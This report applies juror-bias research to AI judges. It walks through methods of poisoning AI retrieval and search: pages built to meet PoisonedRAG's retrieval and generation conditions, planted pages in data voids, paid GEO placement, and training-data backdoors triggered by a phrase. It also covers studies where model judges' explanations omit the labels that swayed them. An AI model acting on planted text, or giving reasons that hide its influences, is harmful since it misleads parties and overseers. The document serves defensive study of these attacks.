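Jurors also forget where they learned things. In *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making* (Ruva and McEvoy, 2008), people read news articles, watched a murder trial five days later, and then said whether particular facts had come from the articles or the trial. Those who had read about the case often attributed facts from the news to the trial. Waiting two more days increased these mistakes but did not change the guilt ratings, so the faulty memory may accompany the bias more than cause it.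 The faulty memory still makes the bias harder to correct, because a juror cannot set aside news she remembers as testimony.

News coverage can influence jurors even when it isn't about the defendant. Locatelli describes how two psychologists, Greene and Loftus, were studying eyewitness testimony when conviction rates in their experiment suddenly dropped. Many participants said they had acquitted because of a recent news story about a man whom a victim had wrongly identified.

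### Whether deliberation cures it

Courts expect jurors to correct one another in the jury room. Ruva and Guenther tested this with 648 students on 126 mock juries. The students watched the trial of a woman charged with murdering her husband. A week earlier, they had read stories against her, stories against her husband, or unrelated stories. On some juries everyone had read the same kind of story, and others were mixed about half and half.

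The bias spread when jurors who had read negative news about the woman deliberated with jurors who had read nothing about the case. The unexposed jurors on these mixed juries became more likely to convict than those who deliberated only with each other, and the mixed juries reached verdicts close to those of fully exposed juries. The exposed jurors may have repeated facts from the news or argued their side better, but the experiment could not show which.

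Mixing jurors who had read oppositely slanted stories worked better. Among jurors who had read stories against the husband, 84% favoured acquittal after deliberating with people who had read the same stories, compared with 64% after deliberating on mixed juries. Deliberation changed jurors' verdicts but not their slanted interpretation of the evidence.

A later experiment, about a woman charged with killing an infant in her care, had a different result. *Your bias is rubbing off on me* (Ruva and Coy, 2020) found that bias against the prosecution spread to jurors who had read nothing about the case, but bias against the defendant did not. Jurors who had read stories against her became more lenient after deliberating, and ended up close to those who had read nothing. One explanation is that discussion reminds jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. The two experiments show that bias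 can spread, but not that it usually does. Both used juries of four to six students, who had only 25 minutes to deliberate in the second.

### The case for a small effect

In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, communication scholar Jon Bruschke argues that other researchers have massively overstated how much publicity affects jurors. He says people forget the news, and cites a study in which participants read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer 17 times. Two weeks later, only one person could recall the name. Real trials often start six months to two years after the arraignment, while most experiments leave a gap of days or weeks. He also expects close attention to the evidence to override whatever a juror once read.

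His main evidence comes from real verdicts. In a 1999 study of federal murder trials, conviction rates were the same for defendants with heavy publicity and those with none, and highest for those with a little. But defendants with more publicity received longer sentences. He found similar results in a 2004 study of federal murder and bank robbery cases in three cities.

Forgetting a name is weak evidence that publicity no longer affects jurors, because they hear the name again in court and may keep an impression after losing the details. The New York participants still showed an effect 14 months after the shooting, although they could have read newer coverage since. The conviction data are stronger evidence, but Locatelli notes that the researchers counted articles without measuring whether they were hostile. Publicised cases also differ from others in ways that could hide a bias. Bruschke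 himself suggests that publicity may bring a defendant more resources, and better lawyers could offset its harm.

A study of Indiana courts by Devine and colleagues may explain why the two sides disagree. They asked judges and lawyers about the publicity and the strength of the evidence in each case, and compared the answers with the jury's verdict. Publicity was related to verdicts overall, but when cases were grouped by strength of evidence, the relation was significant only for those in the middle group, where the evidence was neither weak nor strong. If most prosecutions that reach trial are strong, publicity could decide many close cases while barely changing the overall conviction rate. The smaller effects in more realistic experiments also suggest that Bruschke is right about the average trial.

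### Questioning, delay and moving the trial

Courts can tell jurors to disregard what they have read, or isolate them once the trial starts. They can also question prospective jurors beforehand, delay the trial or move it. *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* (Kerr, 1994) reviewed research on instructions, deliberation, questioning and delay, and concluded that, with few exceptions, the research cast doubt on all four.

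Questioning works well for finding out what people have read and whether they know someone involved, but less well for finding out whether they can be fair, because that depends on jurors judging their own bias accurately. The justices in *Irvin* did not doubt that the jurors were sincere, but gave little weight to their promises to be fair. Ruva (2024), in *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions*, writes that many jurors overrate their ability to ignore coverage, and many judges overrate their ability to rehabilitate such jurors. Screening can even favour less impartial jurors. Locatelli cites research by Butler which found that jurors whose views on the death penalty allow them to serve in capital cases remembered more of the publicity and were more likely to think the defendant guilty, yet were also more confident that he would get a fair trial.

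Kramer, Kerr and Carroll found in 1990 that delaying a trial weakened the effect of factual stories, such as reports of earlier convictions, but not of emotional ones. Press coverage may also resume when the trial begins.

Moving the trial is more likely to work, because it replaces the jurors instead of asking them to forget. In the Sean Bell study, 85% of the New Yorkers knew of the case, compared with 5% of the Bostonians. Federal courts must move a criminal trial on the defendant's request if local prejudice makes a fair one impossible, and they moved the Oklahoma City bombing case for this reason. But moving a trial is expensive, and judges may want the affected community to see justice done. Courts rarely do it, even in capital cases. *The media's impact on the right to a fair trial* (Bakhshay and Haney, 2018) found that coverage of these cases tends to be highly negative and sensational.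 Moving the trial also helps less when the whole country has followed the story.

### An AI judge that has read about a party

The rule that jurors need not be ignorant of a case also suits language models, because developers train them on too much text for total ignorance to be possible. The exposure matters only if it changes the ruling. Nobody can observe how a juror would have voted without the news story, but the operator of an AI judge can rerun the case, using the party's real name in half the runs and an invented name in the rest, and compare the rulings. This gives much better evidence of actual prejudice than voir dire does. Asking the model whether it can be fair has the same weakness as asking a juror, because its answer may not describe what affects its ruling.

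AI models could also confuse their sources, as jurors do. A model can state something it learned in training as though it came from the case file, because its weights don't reliably store where each fact came from. The page references that Brazil's National Council of Justice recommends for summaries would help catch this, but they won't reveal a slanted reading of real evidence such as the cracked wall.

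Delaying the case does not help, because a model's weights do not change with time, and a newer version may have been trained on more text about the dispute. The nearest equivalent to moving the trial is to use a model whose training text ends before the dispute began. It would have no information about the dispute unless it searched the web, though its training text might include the party's older reputation and would lack recent changes in the law. Another company's current model is a weaker substitute, because developers collect much of the same public text. For the same reason, the models on a panel may all have been trained on the same coverage. The experiments on human juries do not show how far bias would spread between models, or how large it would be in any one of them.

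Few people have written about the contractor in a $40,000 dispute, so the model's training text may contain nothing about him. But it probably contains many stories about dishonest builders, and these could affect the ruling much as a news story about another man affected Greene and Loftus's participants. Replacing the contractor's name would not reveal this effect, because the case description would still identify him as a builder.

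## Planting material where an AI judge will find it

Most of a model's training text is older than the dispute it judges, but an AI judge that can search also reads what is online on the day it decides, which a party can still change. In the $40,000 dispute, the homeowner has sent a photograph of a cracked wall, and the AI judge searches for how wide a crack must be to count as a defect. Suppose the contractor's trade group has published a "Residential Crack Standard", under which cracks up to 5 mm wide are normal settling. Unlike a filing with a hidden instruction, the page contains no instructions for the AI judge. The group's members may even believe the standard is correct, but they also benefit from it.

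### How a page gets into the answer

The system first turns the question into a search query, such as "acceptable crack width new extension". In a private collection, a separate model called the retriever converts the query and every stored text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system scores each text by how close its numbers are to the query's and keeps the top few passages, often five or ten. The language model then answers from those passages. On the open web, a search engine ranks the results, partly by each site's reputation, and the AI system may send several queries and discard some of the results.

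A planted text has to rank among the passages the system keeps, and it has to lead the model to the planter's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They can conflict, because a page that only repeats the question would rank well but wouldn't answer it. The paper's attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer. The trade group could do the same with the heading "How wide must a crack be to count as a defect?" and a sentence below it that gives the group's limit of 5 mm.

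In one test, the researchers planted five such texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the AI system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. They did not read the collection or query the model. The result is weak evidence about today's systems, because the language models tested date from 2024 or earlier. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. The attacker must also be able to add texts to the collection. The contractor can't add texts to the American Arbitration Association's collections, but anyone can publish on the web.

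### Tests on live search

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published a page of invented claims on the live web for each of 56 data voids, which are topics with little or no reliable coverage. About a month later they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. The hosting site made the biggest difference.

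| Where the page was | Gemini 3 Flash | ChatGPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sceptical questions did not reliably help, and the chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted material they cited or used. A trade group has an advantage in planting material because it probably already owns an old, well-indexed site.

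An AI system can cite a page without repeating what it says. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted articles containing distinctive made-up details, then measured how often ten AI search platforms cited the articles and how often they repeated the details. Eight of the ten platforms cited an article about an invented concept within a week. After a platform first cited it, 63% of later answers cited it and 32% repeated one of the details. The figures were 36% and 5% for an invented product, and 19% and 3.5% for a matter of opinion that was already widely discussed. These percentages exclude platforms that never cited the article. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article.

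Existing coverage therefore seems to offer some protection. But disputes often depend on narrow questions, and while many sites discuss cracks in walls, few may discuss cracks where a new extension joins an old house.

A party can also add to a page that AI systems already read. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied agents that run many searches and write a long report. Different questions on one topic kept leading these agents to the same Reddit threads and YouTube videos. The researchers simulated an attack by adding about 13 words about an invented product or business to the search result for one such page, without changing the live web. When the agent received that result, its report named the product or business 38–51% of the time, depending on the system. Across all runs, including those where the page never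 came up, the rate was 22–37%.

All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so newer ones may do better. Plausibility also mattered. When the agents saw the planted text, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%. In plausibility, a dull sentence about crack widths is probably more like the roadside service.

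### Pages written for AI systems to recommend

Businesses already do much of this openly through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them, much as search engine optimisation aims for a high place in a list of links. GEO is generally legal if the claims are true. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoGEO, a system that automates the work. It prompts leading models to explain which pages they prefer, turns the explanations into rules and rewrites pages to follow them.

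The same methods can promote a bad product. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote seller-controlled pages in 600 recommendation cases, which made agents recommend flawed products up to 83.2 percentage points more often. Guerra and colleagues, however, found no clear benefit from features such as statistics and an early summary, and could rule out a doubling of the odds. The results are compatible because the SafeGEO agents already had the pages and had to choose between products, while a page in a data void has almost no competition. Skilful writing probably helps most when several pages answer the same question.

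Planting material is also cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and an AI search platform cited one of them within the hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed, but $14 is far less than the $2,500 it costs to file a case with the AAA's AI arbitrator.

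According to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Chinese vendors agree with the client on which AI systems to target, choose keywords and place articles. They question the AI system before and after placing the articles, and count the job as done when the client's brand appears in the answer. The newspaper also recalls an earlier exposé in which AI platforms recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. In the United States, peptide companies have spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence ChatGPT and Google, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

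Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026). These policies are hard to enforce partly because planted text often sits on a mostly legitimate site. Google can stop showing a spam site, but it can't reasonably stop showing Reddit because of one planted comment.

### Publishing in bulk

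Some state-linked networks publish far more than any vendor. The pro-Russian Pravda network has about 150 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It only reposts material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network was aimed at chatbots more than at people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the network, and that they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers.

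Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this explanation. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers found little evidence of grooming and argued that chatbots referred to such sites mainly when better sources had not covered the subject.

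Audits in 2026 found higher rates. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so 70% is closer to a worst case than an average. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outfit. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims and 52% refuted them. Another 31% used the claims without saying where they came from, which leaves the reader no reason to doubt them.

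These rates depend so heavily on the choice of questions that they can't show whether Russian influence is growing. They also can't show that volume matters, because nobody can remove the 3.6 million articles and ask the chatbots again. Alyukov and colleagues' explanation fits the live experiments better, since a single page was often enough where nothing else existed. Bulk publishing may still work by filling many voids at once and by making a claim appear to have many sources, though the contractor's trade group has only one void to fill.

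### Planted training data

Planted pages can also enter a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that about 250 planted documents were enough, and that this number barely changed with the size of the model or its training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text, which is impractical in a very large collection, whereas a trade group could produce 250 documents in a day.

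But the experiment planted backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only in response to a certain trigger. In the main test, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish. It would probably be much harder to convince a model that 5 mm cracks are harmless, because plenty of other training text discusses cracks, while nothing else in the experiment's training data counteracted what the model learned about the trigger. The models were also small by current standards, and the further training that commercial models receive may weaken a backdoor. A backdoor that survived would be useful to a party, because he could put the trigger in his own filing and leave every other case unaffected.

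### Choosing and labelling sources

One defence is to control which sites the system may read. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, from its Russian-language training data. GDI suggests a regularly updated exclusion list for search too. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that sanctions alone do not keep such material out of chatbots, most of which still give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets. An exclusion list also works only against sites that someone has already identified, and nobody would have listed the trade group.

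A list of approved sites is stricter, but a site's reputation may be a poor guide to who wrote a particular page. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on about eight of the ten domains that each AI search platform cited most. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, for one research agent. The agent found 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers worry that the score misses the value of first-hand experience. That loss would matter for restaurant tips, but probably not much for an AI judge ruling on building defects.

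Other systems keep every site but rank authoritative ones higher. RAGRank, one of the defences covered in the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), works this way. Such a ranking could help the trade group, because its members all link to its site.

Operators can also record who published a passage, when, and where its content came from. A date would show whether the group had issued its standard a week after the contractor filed his claim. The software should establish these facts itself and not take them from the page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing authenticates the claim. Telling models to assess their sources' credibility helped only partly in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026).

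Cross-checking compares the retrieved passages for signs of tampering. The system in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reliably detected crude insertions but almost always missed small edits to genuine text, and tuning did not help. If someone changed 2 mm to 5 mm in an otherwise sound building guide, only a reliable outside source would reveal the change. Filters that look for odd writing do worse. Zhang and colleagues found their planted text more fluent than real forum posts, so such a filter would remove the honest posts first.

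### Answering from each passage, then voting

Some planted passages will get past all these checks. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits the damage each one can do. It splits the retrieved passages into small groups, and the model answers from each group separately. The software then combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that appear in many of them. A planted passage can corrupt its own group's answer but not the others. This cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

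The method also allows a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the AI judge retrieves ten passages about the cracked wall and answers from each one separately. Eight support answer A, that the crack is a defect, and two support answer B, that it is normal settling. If planted passages replace *j* of the eight, A has 8 − *j* votes and B has 2 + *j*. A still wins only when

8 − *j* > 2 + *j*, which means *j* < 3.

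If the trade group planted two passages, it would lose by six votes to four. With three it would tie, and with four it would win. The guarantee covers any planted passage, however persuasive, as long as it affects only its own vote. Xiang and colleagues proved that the system would answer at least 38% of one set of news questions correctly, whatever a limited number of planted passages contained. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly. A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), calculates an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the retrieved evidence.

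Voting can't help in a data void, where the planted page may be the only one that answers the question. It also works poorly for questions that need several passages at once, such as a rule on one page and its exception on another.

The calculation also treats each passage as a separate source. If the trade group emails out one press release and four building websites reprint it, the group has planted four passages. Copying can distort the vote even if nobody intends it. All eight passages for A might repeat one magazine article, and if that article is wrong, the vote counts its mistake eight times.

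Such copying is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles would have been outside the sample. The paper also tested AI judges on false claims about invented people, presented first in one report and then in three identical reports from different outlets. The share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models.

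Larger models had other weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the lies after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three identical copies, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted all the lies when the three reports used different wording. When the identical reports came with a note that they were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies, but the two small models largely ignored the note. Newer models may behave differently, but a model's size didn't reliably predict how it handled copies, so an operator would have to test for this.

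Removing the copies before the model sees them is safer, because the model then doesn't have to notice them itself. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) similarly groups related records in advance. Metales and colleagues showed the judge only one report from each chain of copies. In a test with real articles carrying inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the lies without this filtering. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were plain, 14% when an AI model had reworded them, and 34% when the rewording also added invented details. The filtering also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

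Comparing wording did not catch any of the AI rewrites, so the researchers also checked whether a later report named any new people, places or organisations. This check recognised most of the AI rewrites, but only 17% of the ordinary articles journalists had based on another report. The researchers also found no answer to collusion, where separate outlets agree to make the same claim without copying one another. Ten members of the trade group could each write a page about their own experience with 5 mm cracks, and no comparison of the pages would show that they had planned it together.

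A court would apply a standard named in the contract or a limit set by the building code, even if nine websites disagreed. The AI judge should therefore first check whether the contract or the law adopts the trade group's standard. If neither does, the standard is the opinion of an interested group, however many sites repeat it. It might still be useful evidence of what builders normally do. If it is, the contractor can file it himself, and the homeowner can reply that the contractor's own trade group wrote it.

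## Telling a judge to ignore what it has seen

Suppose the AI judge has already read the trade group's page on cracks when the homeowner finds out who wrote it. The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt telling the judge to ignore the page. Courts do much the same when jurors hear something they shouldn't have. They can give an instruction to disregard, which tells jurors to ignore the evidence, or a limiting instruction, which lets jurors use it for only one purpose, such as deciding whether a witness is honest.

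### Why courts presume that it works

American courts presume that jurors follow these instructions. According to Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in 1880 that assuming otherwise would treat jurors as too ignorant to understand the judge or too careless of their duty to obey. Exceptions are rare. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Court held that an instruction was not enough when jurors had heard a co-defendant's confession that also incriminated the defendant, and the co-defendant did not testify.

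Many judges apply the presumption that jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence without believing it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers knew it to be "unmitigated fiction". But the main alternative is to restart the trial with new jurors, which is expensive, and courts seldom do it.

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes the case of John Poole, an 18-year-old sentenced to life in prison in Michigan. His lawyer had not objected when the jury heard an inadmissible statement by Poole's uncle. A court excused the lawyer because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn attention to it. The presumption can therefore be awkward, because courts treat an instruction as effective when a judge has given one but sometimes accept that it could have done harm when a lawyer has failed to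 ask for one.

### Experiments with jurors

In a University of Chicago study in the 1950s, some mock jurors learned that the defendant had insurance. Jurors awarded more money if the judge told them to disregard the insurance than if no one objected to its mention.

Later experiments found less dramatic failures. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. When inadmissible evidence had impressed jurors, telling them to ignore it left a small but consistent effect on verdicts, whichever side the evidence favoured. For evidence that helped the prosecution, instructions were less effective when the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence was obtained illegally.

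How well jurors disregard evidence seems to depend on why the judge excluded it. Sandberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors heard about a wiretap and convicted more often when the judge excluded it as illegally obtained than when he excluded it as unreliable. An unreliable recording gives jurors a reason to doubt what they heard, while an illegally obtained one may still be true.

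Sandberg and colleagues then tried to improve the standard instruction, using a mock case about a fatal shooting in a bar. The inadmissible evidence was the defendant's old conviction. They combined four strategies. At the start, mock jurors promised to disregard any inadmissible evidence and suggested advice for future jurors on how to do so. Later, the judge explained why the conviction was inadmissible, and the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning it.

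In the first study, with 322 people, only the full combination made a significant difference. The researchers ran 15 tests without correcting for the number of tests, so there was about an even chance of getting at least one significant result by luck. The second study, with 624 people, compared the full combination with the alternatives.

| What the mock jurors received | Share who convicted |
|---|---|
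| No mention of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| The old conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The old conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The old conviction, the instruction and the four strategies | 37.2% |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall. The package barely beat the plain instruction (p = 0.049), and only on a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction. The old conviction had almost no effect, so there was little bias to remove. People who received the package convicted less often than those who had never heard about the conviction, so the package may simply have made them more lenient.

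A general lesson about bias did no better. *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested a video that a federal court in Washington state had made to teach jurors about unconscious bias. In the study, 330 students read either news coverage of a murder case or unrelated articles. About nine days later, just before the trial, some of them watched the video. Students who had read the coverage were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce this effect.

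### Experiments with judges

Courts trust judges even more than jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence. When a judge decides a case without a jury, appeal courts presume that she ignored any such evidence she heard, and some judges apply the rules of evidence less strictly in these trials.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), tested this presumption by giving trial judges seven scenarios. Some of the judges saw information that the law told them not to use. It influenced their decisions in five scenarios:

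- a demand that one side had made in a settlement conference
- a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim
- the criminal record of a plaintiff
- information that the government had promised not to rely on at sentencing.

This happened even when the judges had received a reminder that the information was inadmissible, or had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

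The judges did disregard information in the other two scenarios. In one, the authorities had obtained it by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. In the other, judges had to decide whether the police had adequate grounds for a search, and they ignored what the search had turned up. The researchers point out that both scenarios directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may take those rules more seriously, or may find them easier to apply because earlier cases establish which facts count.

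Suppose the homeowner in the $40,000 dispute once offered $25,000 to settle, and the contractor files the email in which she made the offer. American courts exclude such offers as proof of what someone owes, partly because people may make them to end a dispute even when they don't expect to lose. A human arbitrator who has read the email may still find it hard to award the contractor nothing.

### Why people fail to ignore evidence

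One explanation is reactance, the tendency to value a freedom more when someone tries to take it away. A juror told to ignore a confession may pay more attention to it, especially if the judge is forceful. She may also think that the confession is true and that justice requires her to use it.

A juror who is willing to ignore the confession still has to keep it in mind to check that she isn't thinking about it. Wistrich and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which students told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute.

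The instruction may also be hard to understand, because judges often give it in dense legal language. Researchers have spent decades trying to make such instructions clearer, but Sandberg and colleagues think misunderstanding explains only part of the failure.

The last explanation, from the story model, is that the evidence has already shaped how the juror understands everything else, and that this understanding may remain after she sets the evidence aside.

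The explanation about resenting orders doesn't obviously apply to language models, but something close to the last explanation does. The trade group's page stays in the text the model works from even after someone adds an instruction to ignore it.

### A defence of instructions

Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), argues that lawyers are wrong to think these instructions are useless, and also wrong to think trials need them. He thinks they probably work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. He also thinks the common pessimism is harmful, because people who expect every instruction to fail have little reason to find out which ones fail most, or to object when one makes no sense.

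The review by Steblay and colleagues found a small remaining effect, which fits Sklansky's view fairly well because an instruction that partly worked would leave one. But the Chicago experiment suggests that some instructions do harm. Sklansky's argument is therefore a better reason to test each kind of instruction than to trust them in general.

### AI judges that see an earlier score

AI judges often work in stages, so one may see a score or label from an earlier one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, they also told the models that the text was a revision and gave them an earlier score, which they had picked at random from the scores below the pass mark of 4.

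Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the other details in the prompt, such as the number of earlier attempts.

The researchers tested a warning only on GPT-4.1, telling it that earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes must not influence its judgment. On one summary, the earlier score and its accompanying details lowered the new score by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Without the warning, GPT-4.1 gave lower marks after a lower earlier score, but with it, the drop was about the same whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. Asking the model to work through each criterion before scoring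 increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The same warning worked better on a task with correct answers, sorting marketing messages by whether they broke the rules. For 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as though an earlier system had chosen it. Without the warning, the label lowered the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the label, though the sample was too small to rule out a loss of about five points.

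The warning was less effective on 222 other messages that an earlier system had actually mislabelled. Without the warning, seeing the wrong label cut the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. With the warning, the share still fell from 29.7% to 22.5%. GPT-4.1 responded differently to the same warning on different tasks, so an operator can't assume that a warning tested on one kind of case will work on another.

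### Overcorrecting

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how closely a model told to ignore information behaves like one that never saw it. They asked GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with the person's race and gender either included or removed.

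Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the differences between groups, but it also moved the answers further from those the models gave without knowing race or gender. The table shows the average distance from these blind answers in log-odds, where a distance of 1 means the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
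| Race and gender, with no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

A large distance doesn't always change the answer, because a model may be nearly certain of the same answer either way. But in some cases the bias changed direction. GPT-4.1 favoured men in one scholarship decision, and favoured women when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

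Christian and Mazor also put a redacted version of the case into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The differences between groups were no longer detectable, but GPT-4.1's answers still differed from its blind answers by 7.25. The models came closest to their blind answers when they received the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted case, which they usually adopted. Neither model is current, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

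### Influences that the explanation leaves out

A party might hope to tell from an AI judge's written reasons whether it obeyed. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested how far these reasons reveal what affected a verdict. Six older models chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two short stories, and briefly explained each choice. The researchers attached made-up labels about who had written each text and when, then swapped the labels and asked again. The prompt told the models to judge quality, but did not tell them to ignore the labels.

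The figures below for the stories show how many percentage points more often a model chose the first story when that story had the first label in the pair than when it had the second. A negative number means the model chose the story more often when it had the second label.

| Labels | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 16 | 71 | 14 | 0% |
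| Human author / AI author | 16 | 25 | 11 | 0% |
| Educated / uneducated author | 8 | 65 | 46 | 1.5–5.5% |
| Old / young author | 8 | 29 | 15 | 0% |
| Male / female author | −2 | −6 | −2 | 0% |
| Black / white author | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0% |

Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect, unlike in Christian and Mazor's experiment. In that experiment the model was deciding about the person described, while here the label only described the writer of a story.

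Some models mentioned the labels more often when judging factual answers. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations, but its choices still shifted by 32 points when the dates were swapped. A model can therefore mention an influence without resisting it. If the ruling in the $40,000 dispute never mentions the trade group's page, that is poor evidence that the AI judge ignored the page. Rerunning the case without the page would be a better test.

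### When models do discount a bad signal

AI judges sometimes ignore bad information without being told to. Operators often give a judge a reference answer to grade answers against. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct reference with a different one and found that judges tended to ignore the replacement when it contradicted what they had learned in training. When the replacement agreed with what they had learned, they graded against it almost as accurately as against the original.

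This protects against some false references, but the judge was supposed to follow the reference it received. If the building contract set an unusually strict crack limit of 1 mm, an AI judge with the same tendency could apply the ordinary limit instead.

The best result for a warning comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* by Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026). They asked four models to check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. In some runs, the models also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the record's entries, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

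| Model | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the faulty record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

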